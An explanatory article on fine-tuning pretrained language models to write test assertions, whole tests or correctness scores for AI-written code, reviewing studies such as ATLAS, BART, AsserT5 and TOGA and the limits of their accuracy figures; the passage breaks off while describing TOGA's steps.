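# Transfer learning for verifying AI-generated code and its tests

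## What has to be checked, and what is transferred

Transfer learning means training a model on one large body of data and then adapting it to a different task with less data. Much of today's language technology depends on it, and it is also used to check software. A large language model (LLM) learns to produce text from a great deal of English and program code. A second, shorter round of training can teach it to write the check that a test lacks, write a whole test, or estimate from a program's text whether the program is correct. Such a model is a verifier, which means any model or procedure that judges whether code or a test is acceptable. Programs that check formal mathematical proofs about code are called proof checkers instead.

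The need for verifiers has grown with the amount of code that AI systems write. Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that its Claude models wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Google said in April that AI generated 75% of its new code, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Both companies sell AI, and Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that Anthropic's filing does not define "contribution" and relies on internal records.

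People cannot read all of this at the rate it arrives. According to the same filing, the daily volume of code per engineer in the three months to the end of September was more than 45 times the 2024 average. That surely overstates the gain in useful work, but an engineer who wanted to read every line would still have 45 times as much to read each day. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had already warned in June that human review becomes the bottleneck once it falls behind Claude's output. There are signs of a queue elsewhere too. ETN's *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa* reports that LinearB, which sells software for managing development teams, looked at 2.7 million proposed code changes. Those made by AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) waited over five times longer for review than other changes. Slow reading may not explain the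 whole wait, since an agent's change often has no human owner to push it through.

### A function and its test

A unit test runs one small piece of a program and checks the result. Here is a Python function that returns the contents of a file in a notes folder, with a test that writes a note called a.txt and reads it back:

```python
import os

NOTES = "notes"

def read_note(name):
    with open(os.path.join(NOTES, name)) as f:
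        return f.read()

def test_read_note():
    with open(os.path.join(NOTES, "a.txt"), "w") as f:
        f.write("buy milk")
    result = read_note("a.txt")
    assert result == "buy milk"
```

The function `read_note` is the focal method, the function that this test targets. Everything in the test before the last line is the test prefix, which sets up the situation and runs the code without checking anything. The last line is an assertion, a statement that must be true for the test to pass. It serves as the test oracle, the part of a test that determines whether the observed behaviour is right. Most unit tests use an assertion as the oracle, but some use an expected exception instead. For example, a test might require `read_note` to raise an error when the note does not exist.

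The test passes if the notes folder exists. This is a little evidence of functional correctness, which means that the code gives the required output on the inputs its specification covers. But the evidence is limited to the inputs somebody has tried, so far just one file containing one line.

### The oracle problem

Running code shows what it does, but not what it should do. For example, calling `read_note` for a note that does not exist raises a Python error. The author may have wanted that, or may have wanted an empty string because the screen that displays notes cannot handle errors. Running the code again cannot settle this, because the answer has to come from a specification, the documentation or a person who knows what was intended. Researchers in software testing call this the oracle problem.

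The problem is worse when a language model writes the tests and has little besides the code to go on. If someone had written `f.readline()` in place of `f.read()`, the function would return only the first line of a note. The test above would still pass, because its note has only one line. A model given only the faulty function might write a two-line note, work out what the function returns, and assert that the first line is the right answer. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, call this a fault-enforcing test, which passes on the faulty code and fails once somebody fixes the fault. That failure is a false alarm, a term that covers any assertion that fails on correct code and any verifier's rejection of correct code.

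Human testers also face the oracle problem, but when a new test fails, they try to find out whether the code or the test is wrong. Automatic generators usually treat the code as correct and repair or discard the failing test, which removes the one signal that might have exposed the fault. Charoosaei and colleagues cite an earlier study of small, function-level programs in which fault detection fell from 25% to about 14% when the tests were generated from faulty code.

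Researchers need known faults to measure such things, and they often make their own by deliberately adding a small fault to a copy of a program. The copy is called a mutant, and a test kills it by passing on the original and failing on the mutant. The `readline` version of `read_note` is a mutant. The one-line test does not kill it, but a test that expects both lines of a two-line note would. Some mutants are equivalent to the original on every input, so no test can kill them. No general procedure can identify all of these, so Charoosaei and colleagues kept only the mutants that at least one trial test had killed.

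### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Pretraining, the large first stage of transfer learning, needs no labeled data. A common method hides or deletes some of the words in a text and trains the model to restore them. Since the original text supplies the answers, any book or public code repository can serve as training data. The model has to learn grammar and a good deal about what words mean to restore prose, and syntax and which names and operations tend to go together to restore code.

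Fine-tuning is further training of the same model on examples of the target task, with the answers included. In *Generating Accurate Assert Statements for Unit Test Cases using Pretrained Transformers*, Tufano, Drain and colleagues (2020) fine-tune a model on test-assertion pairs. The input is a test with its assertion removed, together with the focal method, and the answer is the assertion the developer wrote. In one pair, the test `testLength` builds two sets of bits, the focal method is `length`, and the missing assertion states that the two lengths are equal. Removing the last line of `test_read_note` and pairing the rest of the test with `read_note` would make another such input, with the removed line as the answer.

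Training is split into two stages because text is plentiful and examples of the actual task are scarce. Tufano and colleagues pretrained on 160 gigabytes of English and 25 gigabytes of Java code, but had only about 150,000 pairs for fine-tuning. Each pair requires a test that somebody wrote and a reliable guess at which function it targets. Pretraining is meant to teach the model enough for these scarce examples to suffice. For instance, a name such as `length` or `read_note` already means something to a reader of English, and a model that learned from English prose can use that meaning when predicting what a test should check.

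### Three kinds of trained verifier

Trained verifiers produce different kinds of output, so they differ in what else is needed to reach a verdict on the code.

| The model writes | Input | Output | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| An assertion | A test without its assertion, and the focal method | The missing assertion | Completing a test that a developer or a tool has begun |
| A whole test | The code, often with its latest change marked | A test ready to run, prefix and oracle together | Guarding a code change against later breakage |
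| A score | A task description and one or more candidate programs | A number, a ranking or a choice of the best program | Selecting among candidates; training another model |

A model that writes assertions supplies only the oracle. A person or a tool such as EvoSuite, which automatically generates tests for Java programs, has to supply the prefix, and running the finished test gives the verdict. The prefix also limits which faults the model can find. Given the prefix of `test_read_note`, even a perfect assertion cannot expose the `readline` fault, because the two versions of the function return the same thing for a one-line note.

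Models that write whole tests also choose the inputs, so they can try the two-line note. In the experiments of Charoosaei and colleagues, which follow the design of several existing tools, the model receives the code before and after a change, writes a test aimed at the changed lines, and revises it for up to six rounds using the results of running it. The tools accept a test only if it passes on the code under test. This rule filters out broken tests, but when the code is faulty, it also rejects every test that exposes the fault.

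An execution-free scorer predicts whether a program is correct by reading its text, without running it. This is useful because running code requires a prepared environment and good test cases, and such test cases are scarce. In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) trained execution-free scorers on programming contest problems. Each scorer reads two to five programs written by a language model, exactly one of which is fully correct, and picks the one it judges best. The researchers had run all the programs beforehand to find out which were correct, so execution is needed only to create the training data.

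Such scorers have two main uses. In best-of-N selection, a model generates N candidate programs and the user keeps the one that the verifier ranks highest. This can improve the final program without changing the model that wrote the candidates, though it cannot help when all N are wrong. A scorer can also serve as a reward model, which gives each candidate a numerical score used to choose among candidates or to train another model to produce higher-scoring programs. An error does more harm in training than in selection, because overrating a type of bad program can train the other model to write more programs of that type, while overrating a bad program during selection lets only that program through.

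### Three transfers

The claim that a verifier's skill transfers can mean at least three things, and it is easy to treat evidence for one as evidence for the others.

One kind of transfer is from general text and code to checking tasks, such as judging programs or writing assertions. Researchers can test for this by fine-tuning the same kind of model with and without pretraining. Tufano and colleagues did so and found that pretraining raised the share of cases in which the model's first attempt exactly matched the developer's assertion from 38% to 62%. This is good evidence of transfer, but it concerns agreement with developers, and a model can agree with developers often without catching many bugs.

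Another transfer is from developer-written code to AI-written code. The pairs in that experiment, including the test set, come from more than 9,000 open-source projects, so the 62% holds for tests of the kind that developers write and publish. Code from an AI system may go wrong in other places and in other ways. Only a trial on AI-written code, with independent knowledge of which programs are correct, can show how well a verifier works on it. *Aletheia* does not need this transfer because it uses AI-written programs for both training and evaluation. Venkatkrishna and colleagues do test a related shift, from weaker code-writing models to stronger ones, such as from the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 to the 70-billion-parameter version. A good result there would not justify trusting a verifier trained only on human-written code. The comparison also does not cover the coding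 agents of late 2026, which are much stronger than any model in it.

For safety, the most important transfer is from functional correctness to safety properties. A safety property is a requirement that something harmful never happens, whatever the input, and security requirements are the main case. (The term has a narrower technical meaning in formal verification.) Functional correctness requires certain outputs on the inputs that a specification covers, and a tester can sample those inputs. A safety property also covers inputs that no specification mentions and no ordinary user would type, including those an attacker picks because nobody thought of them. That is why `read_note` can pass its test even though it is insecure.

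The training data make it doubtful that a verifier would learn the second skill while learning the first. In *Aletheia*, a program counts as correct if it passes all of the roughly 25 test cases for its problem, so the verifier never sees a program that passes every test but counts as bad. Programs with security flaws tend to be of this kind. The verifier might still have learned something relevant during pretraining, when it may well have read about security flaws. Testing whether it uses that knowledge requires giving it code with known flaws and counting how many it finds.

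Figures from practice can blur the distinction between ordinary bugs and security flaws. Anthropic has an automated Claude reviewer that checks every proposed change to its code for both. In a retrospective analysis, Anthropic found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. This is encouraging about bugs in general, but the figure does not separate out security flaws, so it cannot be used to judge how well the reviewer finds them.

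Someone who fine-tunes a model on developers' tests and then uses it to decide whether an agent's code is safe to release is relying on all three transfers at once. The 62% is evidence only about the step from general text to checking.

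## How to fine-tune a pretrained model on test and assertion pairs

The usual method for teaching a model to write assertions comes from the 2020 study by Tufano and colleagues. A team collects developer-written tests, identifies the function each test targets, removes the assertion, and splits the examples into training and test sets. It then chooses a pretrained model, fine-tunes it, and has it generate assertions for tests it has not seen. Later teams have replaced most of the components but kept the order of the steps. Some steps that seem routine largely determine what the final accuracy figure means.

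### Collecting tests and finding the focal method

Tufano and colleagues took their pairs from a dataset that Watson, Tufano and colleagues (2020) built for *On Learning Meaningful Assert Statements for Unit Test Cases*, which introduced an earlier model called ATLAS. Watson and colleagues searched GitHub for Java projects that use JUnit 4, a popular testing framework, and found 9,275. They kept only the roughly 750,000 tests with exactly one assertion, so that the whole test could count as context for that assertion.

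They then dropped about 280,000 tests whose assertions contained tokens (the words and symbols that make up code) that were neither among the 1,000 most common in the dataset nor present in the test or the focal method. After they also removed duplicates, 188,154 pairs remained.

The vocabulary rule matters for training a verifier because it discards tests in which the oracle holds information that the code does not. Suppose a developer works out on paper that a tax calculator should return 1847.50 and writes a test for that value. The number is rare and appears in neither the rest of the test nor the function, so the rule discards the pair. The dataset therefore leans towards assertions that a model can put together from common words and the code it is given.

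Java tests don't specify which method they target, so Watson and colleagues had to guess. They chose the method called inside the assertion or, if there was none, the last method called before it. *ReAssert* (2020), a paper on a competing model, describes this linking technique as "very simple and imprecise". ATLAS looks for any method with the same name as the one called, first in the same package and then in the whole project.

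The guess can also depend on the assertion that the model is supposed to predict. In `testLength`, the example with the two sets of bits, the lines before the assertion only create the sets, and the test calls `length` only inside the assertion. The rule therefore has to read the assertion to find the focal method, and the model then gets `length` as part of its input. Watson and colleagues acknowledge this, and reply that in real use a developer knows which method she wants to test. That is fair when a developer uses the model, but less convincing for an automatic verifier, which would have to find the focal method itself.

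A larger dataset, *Methods2Test* (2022), uses stricter rules. It matches names first, so a test class called `CalculatorTest` belongs to the class `Calculator`, and `testAdd` belongs to `add`. If no method name matches, it accepts the pair only if the test calls exactly one method of that class. It discards every other test. This produced 887,646 pairs, or 780,944 without duplicates. The links are more reliable, but the tests come disproportionately from projects with consistent naming.

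### Masking the assertion

Masking replaces the assertion with a marker. With a comment standing in for the marker, the input for `testLength` looks like this:

```java
// the test, without its assertion
public void testLength() {
    BitSet bset = new BitSet();
    ImmutableBitSet ibset = new ImmutableBitSet(bset);
    // the missing assertion goes here
}

// the focal method
public int length() {
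    return this.bitSet.length();
}
```

The answer is `Assert.assertEquals(bset.length(), ibset.length())`. Write tm′ for the masked test, fm for the focal method and a for the developer's assertion. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters to make P(a | tm′ + fm), the probability of the assertion given the masked test and the focal method, as large as possible over all the training pairs. The model writes one token at a time, so the logarithm of this probability is a sum over the tokens a₁, a₂, … of the assertion:

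log P(a | tm′ + fm) = Σₜ log P(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, tm′ + fm)

Training minimises the negative of this sum, the cross-entropy loss. The penalty at each position grows as the model assigns less probability to the token the developer wrote next.

This loss is computed without running the test, so it can penalize an assertion that is equivalent to the developer's but worded differently as much as one that is false. The model learns to imitate developers, and any skill at finding bugs is a by-product. Most focal methods in the training data presumably work, since developers published them with their tests. A model can therefore do well in training by inferring the expected behaviour from the code, which leads to fault-enforcing tests when the code is wrong.

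### Splitting the data

Most of these studies train on about 80% of the pairs, use 10% for validation (for instance, to decide when to stop training) and hold back 10% for the final test. The danger is leakage, which means the test set contains something the model has in effect already seen. *Unit Test Case Generation with Transformers and Focal Context* (2020), which trains a model on the Methods2Test pairs to write whole tests, puts all the pairs from one code repository on the same side of the split. Watson and colleagues removed exact duplicates but don't describe a rule for keeping each project's tests together.

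Near copies seem to be common in the dataset. Replacing the names in the code with generic labels shrank it from 188,154 pairs to 158,096, a drop of about one in six, because pairs that had differed only in their names became identical.

*A Large-scale Empirical Study on Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Unit Testing* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports scores for several methods on a dataset derived from the one behind ATLAS. One method finds the most similar test in the training data and copies its assertion. It matches the developer's assertion exactly in 36.26% of cases, compared with 31.42% for ATLAS after a day and a half of training. This also suggests that a good part of any score on this data could come from something close to looking up the answer. Someone who wants to check a new project should therefore expect lower scores.

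### Training and generating

Tufano and colleagues chose BART, a model with about 400 million parameters, in which an encoder reads the whole input and a decoder writes the output. They first pretrained it for 40 passes over 160 gigabytes of English (books, Wikipedia and news articles), hiding 30% of the tokens and shuffling the sentences. They then pretrained it for ten passes over 25 gigabytes of Java from 26,000 GitHub repositories with at least 50 stars each, deleting 20% of the tokens. Finally, they fine-tuned it on 150,523 of the 188,154 test and assertion pairs. They kept the original names in the code so that the model could use what it had learned about words.

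The model generates assertions with beam search, which extends the k most probable partial assertions at each step and ends with k ranked candidates. Top-1 accuracy counts only the first candidate, while top-5 accuracy counts a success if any of the first five is right. The best model of Tufano and colleagues scored 62.47% at top-1, 77.94% at top-5 and 84.74% at top-50. The higher figures matter only when a developer can pick the right assertion from the list, so top-1 is the relevant number for an automatic verifier.

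"Right" here means an exact match, in which every token is the same as the developer's. This standard is hard to meet because the assertions that ATLAS generated averaged about 17 tokens. A model that got each token right 95% of the time, independently of the others, would match only about 42% of assertions of that length.

### What pretraining contributed

The rise from 38% to 62% is between the first and last of four versions of the model, all fine-tuned the same way.

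| Pretraining | Exact matches among 18,815 test pairs | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7,106 | 37.77% |
| Java only | 11,183 | 59.44% |
| English only | 11,430 | 60.75% |
| English, then Java | 11,754 | 62.47% |

Pretraining of any kind adds more than 20 percentage points, mostly because the model chooses better what to check and which names to use. Grammar barely changed, since the version with no pretraining already wrote valid Java 99.54% of the time, against 99.58% for the best version. Tufano and colleagues find the effect of English pretraining particularly striking and attribute it to the meaning of names.

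These results don't show that English is as good as code for this purpose, or better, because the English version processed roughly 26 times as much data, with 40 passes through the larger body of text against ten through the smaller. The Java version came within 1.3 points of it on a small fraction of the training. Java may well be worth more per gigabyte, but only a matched comparison could show that. The study also gives a single figure for each version, so some of the 1.7 points that Java adds on top of English could be the luck of one training run. Part of the large gap at the top of the table may come from training 400 million parameters from scratch on 150,000 examples. A smaller network might have done better without pretraining.

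Leakage is also a concern, because the Java used for pretraining and the test pairs both come from public GitHub projects. Tufano and colleagues list this as a threat to their results. They respond that the tests in the pretraining text had no marker and no focal method next to them, and that the pretrained model could not produce correct assertions before fine-tuning. The second point is weak, because a model that has never learned what the marker means will fail whether or not it has memorised the test, and fine-tuning might let it use what it memorised.

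The English-only version in the table reached 60.75% without any Java pretraining, so test code leaked during pretraining cannot explain most of the benefit. It could explain some or all of the last 1.7 points.

Tufano and colleagues claim an 80% relative improvement over ATLAS in top-1 accuracy, but in their own table accuracy rises from 26.40% for ATLAS to 62.47% for BART, an improvement of about 137%. The 26.40% is also odd, because Watson and colleagues report 4,968 exact matches among 15,810 test pairs, or 31.42%, for a version of ATLAS that works on code with generic labels in place of names. Dividing 4,968 by 18,815, the size of the other test set, gives 26.40%. The version of ATLAS that read ordinary code, as BART did, scored 17.66% on that larger set. BART's improvement is about 99% over 31.42% and about 254% over 17.66%, neither of which matches the claimed 80%. BART clearly did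 better, but it also had a hundred times as many parameters as ATLAS, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of pretraining the way the four-way table can.

### AsserT5

Five years later, Primbs, Fein and Fraser (2025) took the same approach in *AsserT5* with CodeT5-large, an encoder-decoder model with about 770 million parameters. Others had already pretrained this model on code, so they only had to fine-tune it.

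Primbs and colleagues took their pairs from Methods2Test and filtered them heavily. Of the 780,944 pairs, 562,836 still had both the test and the focal method available online. They removed focal methods that only construct an object, files that their software could not parse, and very long tests. They accepted only eight common forms of assertion, including two that expect an exception, and left out any assertion with a custom error message. Tests with several assertions were allowed this time, and each assertion became a separate example in which it was masked and the others were left in place. All the examples made from one test went to the same side of the split, and no focal method had tests in both the training and test sets.

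They trained all the parameters for ten epochs (passes through the data) with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and batches of 38 examples, on one GPU with 80 GB of memory. The input could be up to 386 tokens long and the output up to 64. They truncated longer inputs at the end but always kept the marker for the missing assertion.

#### Replacing names with labels

Primbs and colleagues tried two versions of the code. The raw version keeps the original text, while the abstract version replaces each name and value with a numbered label that gives its type, a technique taken from ATLAS. In `testLength`, the assertion would become something like `assertEquals(VAR_0.METHOD_0(), VAR_1.METHOD_0())`. A dictionary for each example records what every label stands for, so software can turn the model's output back into working code.

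ATLAS needed labels because its data contained 695,433 different tokens and its vocabulary had room for only 1,000. Labels raised its accuracy from 17.66% to 31.42%, although the test sets differed slightly. Watson and colleagues point out that a label that occurs only in the assertion cannot be translated back into a token. They reduced this problem by leaving the 1,000 most common tokens unlabelled.

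AsserT5 scored 59.5% with names replaced by labels (the abstract model) and 51.2% with the original names (the raw model), even though labels hide words that pretraining taught the model to read. Newer models also no longer need labels to avoid running out of vocabulary, because they split rare names into familiar pieces. The raw model was better at picking the type of assertion, with a precision of 85.1% against 82.9%. But among the cases where each model had correctly picked `assertEquals`, the abstract model got the rest right 61.6% of the time and the raw model 49.9%. Names may help a model decide what kind of check to make, while labels make the arguments easier to fill in because there are far fewer options. The advantage of labels may also be confined to exact match, because the raw model found more real bugs (33 against 20, out of 138).

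#### Giving the model more context

Primbs and colleagues also varied what the model could see, using raw code throughout.

| Assertions allowed per test | Examples in the dataset | Accuracy with the test only | Accuracy with the test and focal method |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 140,897 | 37.23% | 43.95% |
| Up to five | 411,132 | 45.49% | 49.38% |
| Up to ten | 555,883 | 47.81% | 51.21% |

Including the focal method helps in every row, by 3 to 7 points. Tufano and colleagues had found a similar effect of about 10%. It might help more if the whole method always fit in the input. With one assertion per test, 14.2% of the inputs were too long with the focal method, compared with 2.1% without it.

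The other assertions in a test seem to help too. A model trained on tests with up to five assertions, without the focal method, did better than one trained on single-assertion tests with the focal method. Primbs and colleagues conclude that existing assertions can make up for a missing focal method. That may be right, but some of the gain could come from more training data, since the first model's dataset was almost three times as large. The models also had different test sets, and the first model's may have been easier because developers often write several similar assertions in a row.

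The top row is probably the most relevant to checking AI-written code. Existing assertions are useful because somebody who knew the intended behaviour wrote them. When an AI system writes a test from scratch, there are no existing assertions, or the same system wrote them all.

#### Rebuilding the older models

To compare AsserT5 with earlier work, Primbs and colleagues retrained the older models on their own data, with up to ten assertions per test. ATLAS scored at most 2.2%, and the BART recipe scored 2.0%, down from 62.47% in its original study. A modified version of TOGA, which chooses between an exception and an ordinary assertion before writing one, came closest to AsserT5 with 25.6%.

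The fall from 62% to 2% is probably due mainly to faulty reconstruction. Harder data can't be the main reason, because raw AsserT5 reached 51.2% on the same data. The published materials for ATLAS lacked the training code, so Primbs and colleagues used a substitute based on the documentation. The raw version of their ATLAS could produce only twelve different assertions, and 26,315 times it gave the same one, an `assertEquals` with unknown words in place of all the names. BART had no published materials, so they followed the original researchers' advice, but did the code pretraining on the public CodeSearchNet dataset instead of the 25 gigabytes of Java. When the rebuilt BART correctly chose `assertEquals`, it completed the assertion correctly only 1.3% of the time, yet it got 47.2% of the `assertTrue` assertions right. A model that had learned the task in general would probably not be so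 uneven. Primbs and colleagues mention the different data, the settings and errors in their reconstruction as possible causes for ATLAS.

Shang and colleagues' results independently support the original BART result. They fine-tuned PLBART, a model with BART's design that was pretrained on code and text, on data derived from the ATLAS dataset, and it reached 53.92%. CodeT5-base, a smaller relative of the model AsserT5 is built on, reached 60.26%, so about 60% is an ordinary score on that data. The claim that AsserT5 is more than twice as precise as earlier models is much less secure, since it depends on the rebuilt versions of those models.

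Primbs and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini, a small general-purpose model from OpenAI, without fine-tuning. They described the task, asked for ten assertions ranked by suitability, and discarded replies that contained fewer than ten or did not follow the format. The model's first suggestion matched the developer's assertion in 24.9% of cases. They ran this test in September 2024, so the result is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. It may also be a poor measure of GPT-4o-mini's ability, because the model had not been shown how the developers in this dataset phrase their assertions.

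### Larger models and cheaper tuning

Since AsserT5, the main change in the choice of model has been scale. For a 2025 conference paper, Shang and colleagues fine-tuned 37 public models with between 60 million and 16 billion parameters. On assertions, CodeLlama-7b (7 billion parameters) scored 71.42% and DeepSeek-Coder-6b scored 70.57%. Both are decoder-only models, which treat the input and the answer as one continuous text. CodeT5p-220m, an encoder-decoder model about a thirtieth of the size, scored 61.76%. The improvement of about ten points is real but modest for so much more computation, and the gains shrink as the models grow. Among models with fewer than a billion parameters, Shang and colleagues recommend encoder-decoder models.

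Using public models also makes leakage harder to rule out, because they were trained on enormous collections of public code and the ATLAS projects have been on GitHub since at least 2019. Shang and colleagues looked for leakage by testing models on a company's private code. DeepSeek-Coder-6b wrote correct tests for 31.14% of the private functions, close to its 33.68% on public ones. This is reassuring for whole tests, but there was no such check for the 71.42% on single assertions, where a model could succeed by memorising one line.

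Fine-tuning every parameter of a large model takes a lot of memory, so many teams now use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones. The best-known method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), replaces a large parameter matrix W with W + AB, where A and B are thin matrices, and trains only A and B. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it has almost 16.8 million entries. If A has 16 columns and B has 16 rows, they have 131,072 entries in total, less than 1% as many.

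Storhaug and Li (2024), in *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation*, compared LoRA and two other parameter-efficient methods with full fine-tuning on ten models, using about 7,400 training examples from Methods2Test. Because the models were decoder-only, Storhaug and Li computed the loss only on the answer tokens, which gave the models the same objective that BART had. For the largest model, with 16 billion parameters, LoRA trained about 13 million parameters on one processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, while full fine-tuning needed six with 40 gigabytes each.

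LoRA lost little or nothing in quality. It produced the tests most similar to the developers' for five of the ten models, and full fine-tuning did so for three. For CodeLlama-7B, only LoRA made the tests more similar to the developers', while full fine-tuning made them slightly less similar. LoRA can also do less damage to a model's existing abilities. Storhaug and Li checked this by running the tests that each model wrote for a separate set of programming problems. For CodeGen2-7B, the share that passed fell from 22.6% to 12.8% after full fine-tuning, but only to 20.7% after LoRA. They describe such losses as mostly trivial across the ten models, which seems to understate the loss for CodeGen2-7B. These results all come from models that write whole tests. LoRA should save about as much memory for a model that writes assertions, but its effect on accuracy might differ.

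Other recent approaches change the model's input. *Improving Deep Assertion Generation via Fine-Tuning Retrieval-Augmented Pre-trained Language Models* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) combines fine-tuning with retrieval, so that the model draws on an outside source as well as the test and the focal method. This lets the model use the near copies that worked so well for the look-up method, and it should help most in projects that resemble old ones. *An empirical study of LoRA-based fine-tuning of large language models for automated test case generation* (2026) replaces the code with requirements in plain English, from which the model writes test cases and the steps to carry them out. After LoRA, an open model with 8 billion parameters performed about as well as GPT-4 models that had not been fine-tuned. The change of input may matter more than the change of method, because a requirement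 gives the model a source for the right answer other than the code under test.

### Where exact match goes wrong

Almost all the accuracy figures for assertions so far count only exact matches, a measure that often treats correct assertions as wrong. Primbs and colleagues give the example of `assertEquals(0, list.size())` and `assertTrue(list.isEmpty())`, which both check that a list is empty. If the developer wrote one and the model writes the other, the model's assertion is counted as wrong. Tufano and colleagues found several cases like this in their own results, including `assertEquals(0, status)` where the developer had written `assertTrue(status == 0)`, and the same two arguments in the opposite order.

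Nobody has a good estimate of how common this is. Watson and colleagues read 100 of the assertions that ATLAS had got "wrong" and judged ten acceptable. But they chose 25 from each of four levels of similarity to the developer's assertion, so the 10% rate can't be applied to all the rejected assertions. Such judgements are also harder than they look. One of the ten was `assertSame(input, result)`, where the developer had written `assertEquals("Blablabla", result)` and `input` held that same text. In Java, `assertSame` requires the same object in memory, while `assertEquals` on text only requires the same characters. If somebody later changed the function to return a new copy of the text, the developer's assertion would still pass, but the model's would raise a false alarm.

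Differences in how assertions are written can dominate exact-match scores. Shang and colleagues tried six chat models without fine-tuning, and none got more than 4.89% of the assertions exactly right. One reason was that the models wrote `assertNull(test)` where the dataset has `org.junit.Assert.assertNull(test)`, which is the same check with its package and class name included. When the same models wrote whole tests, which Shang and colleagues judged by running them, GPT-3.5 produced a correct test 49.16% of the time, compared with 33.68% for the best fine-tuned model.

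So fine-tuning partly teaches a model the style of its dataset. This doesn't undermine Tufano and colleagues' pretraining experiment, because all four versions had learned that style from the same pairs. But it makes exact match alone a nearly meaningless way to compare a fine-tuned model, such as AsserT5, with a general-purpose one, such as GPT-4o-mini.

Exact match can also give too much credit. One of the common assertions that the BART model predicted correctly is `assertNotNull(client)`, which passes whenever `client` is not null. The prediction gets full credit even though the assertion would miss nearly any fault in the client.

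Measures of partial similarity don't solve the problem. The most common is BLEU, a machine translation score that counts the short sequences of words two texts share, and raw AsserT5 scores 87.7% on it. Watson and colleagues count the token changes needed to turn a wrong assertion into the developer's, and find that three are enough in half of the cases. But `assertFalse(list.isEmpty())` is only one token away from `assertTrue(list.isEmpty())`, and it checks for the opposite. A verifier that made this mistake would reject correct code and accept faulty code, while scoring well on similarity. Shang and colleagues advise researchers to run generated tests instead of comparing their text. For a verifier, that means running each assertion on a correct version of the program and on a faulty one, and checking whether it passes on the first and fails on the second.

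## How to tell whether generated assertions find bugs

Running an assertion on faulty and correct code requires two versions of a program. These can be the code before and after a real bug was fixed, or a mutant and the correct program it was made from.

### Running an assertion on two versions

The procedure has four steps:

1. Add the generated assertion to its test prefix and compile the test.
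2. Run the test on the correct version.
3. Run it on the faulty version.
4. Count the assertion as finding the fault only if the test passes on the correct version and fails on the faulty one.

Suppose a test prefix for `read_note` writes a two-line note, "buy milk" and "call Ana", and reads it back as `result`. The faulty version is the `readline` mutant, which returns only the first line and its line break.

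| Assertion | Correct version | Faulty version | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| `result == "buy milk\ncall Ana"` | passes | fails | finds the fault |
| `result is not None` | passes | passes | misses the fault |
| `result == "buy milk"` | fails | fails | false alarm |
| `result == "buy milk\n"` | fails | passes | false alarm that also protects the fault |

It is worth first running the test prefix, without the assertion, on both versions. If the faulty version crashes before the test reaches the assertion, the test fails regardless of the assertion, and even `assert True` would count as finding the bug.

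Researchers summarize the results with three main measures. The false-alarm rate is the share of generated assertions that fail on correct code, usually counting only those that compile. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill. Computing it doesn't require a collection of real bugs, but real faults can be subtler than mutants. Unique bugs are those that only one tool in the comparison finds, so their number depends heavily on which other tools the researchers included.

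### AsserT5 on real bugs

Primbs and colleagues tested AsserT5 this way using Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from open-source Java projects. Each bug comes with a faulty version, a fixed version and at least one developer-written test that exposes it. After filtering, they had 244 tests covering 138 bugs. They replaced the assertion that exposed the bug in each test with one written by the model, then ran the test on both versions.

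| Result for the 244 tests | Names replaced by labels | Original names |
|---|---|---|
| Does not compile | 75 | 60 |
| Fails on the fixed version | 64 | 84 |
| Passes on both versions | 57 | 45 |
| Fails only on the faulty version | 48 | 55 |

Some bugs have several tests, so the 55 successes of the model that reads original names correspond to 33 of the 138 bugs, or 24%. The model that reads labels found 20 bugs, including 14 of those 33. False alarms made up 38% of the compiled assertions from the model that reads labels and 46% of those from the model that reads original names.

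Some of the failures were close to the right answer. For one bug, the developer had written `assertTrue(success)` and the model wrote `assertFalse(success)`. For another, the model expected 1 where the right value was -1. A developer could easily correct such slips in an editor, as Primbs and colleagues suggest, but in automatic verification nobody does, and an inverted assertion gives the wrong verdict on both the buggy and the fixed version.

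Some conditions also favored the model. The person who wrote each prefix knew about the bug and chose inputs that trigger it, so the model only had to supply the correct result. When the names of a test and its target did not match, the researchers could use the bug fix to help locate the focal method. They also left out 277 tests whose failing assertion was in a separate helper method, and they expect the model would have failed on nearly all of them.

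#### Why this is a test of regression checking

AsserT5 generated each assertion with the fixed code as input, so the experiment shows whether the model can describe correct behaviour well enough for a test to fail if the old bug returns. This is regression checking, which protects working code against later changes.

Discovering an unknown bug is harder because the only code available is the faulty code. Given the `f.readline()` version of `read_note`, a model might plausibly treat returning one line as the intended behavior and generate an assertion that checks for it. To measure discovery, researchers would have to generate the assertion from the faulty version and use the fixed version only to judge the result. The criterion for success would stay the same, but the model's input would no longer contain the right answer. Primbs and colleagues leave this to future research, so the 33 bugs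 are weak evidence of how many AsserT5 would find in code that nobody has fixed yet.

### TOGA and its 57 bugs

*TOGA* (Dinella, Ryan and colleagues, 2021) aims to find bugs already in the code. EvoSuite can miss these bugs because it runs the program and writes assertions that record what it did. If a bug makes a stack's `pop` method do nothing, EvoSuite will push an item, pop it, see that the stack still holds one item, and assert that the stack should not be empty. TOGA avoids this by predicting the intended behaviour from the test prefix, the method's signature and its documentation, so it can work even if nobody has written the method yet.

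It uses two fine-tuned copies of CodeBERT, a model pretrained on code and natural language, with a rule-based program between them:

1. A classifier predicts whether the prefix should cause an exception. If so, TOGA wraps the prefix in code that fails unless an exception occurs, and stops there.
2. If no exception is expected, the rule-based program fills in templates to produce candidate assertions. For a true-or-false variable, the candidates state that it is true or that it is false. For a number, they compare it with values from the prefix or with constants that are common in the training data.
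3. A ranking model scores the candidates, and TOGA outputs the best one, or none if the score is too low.

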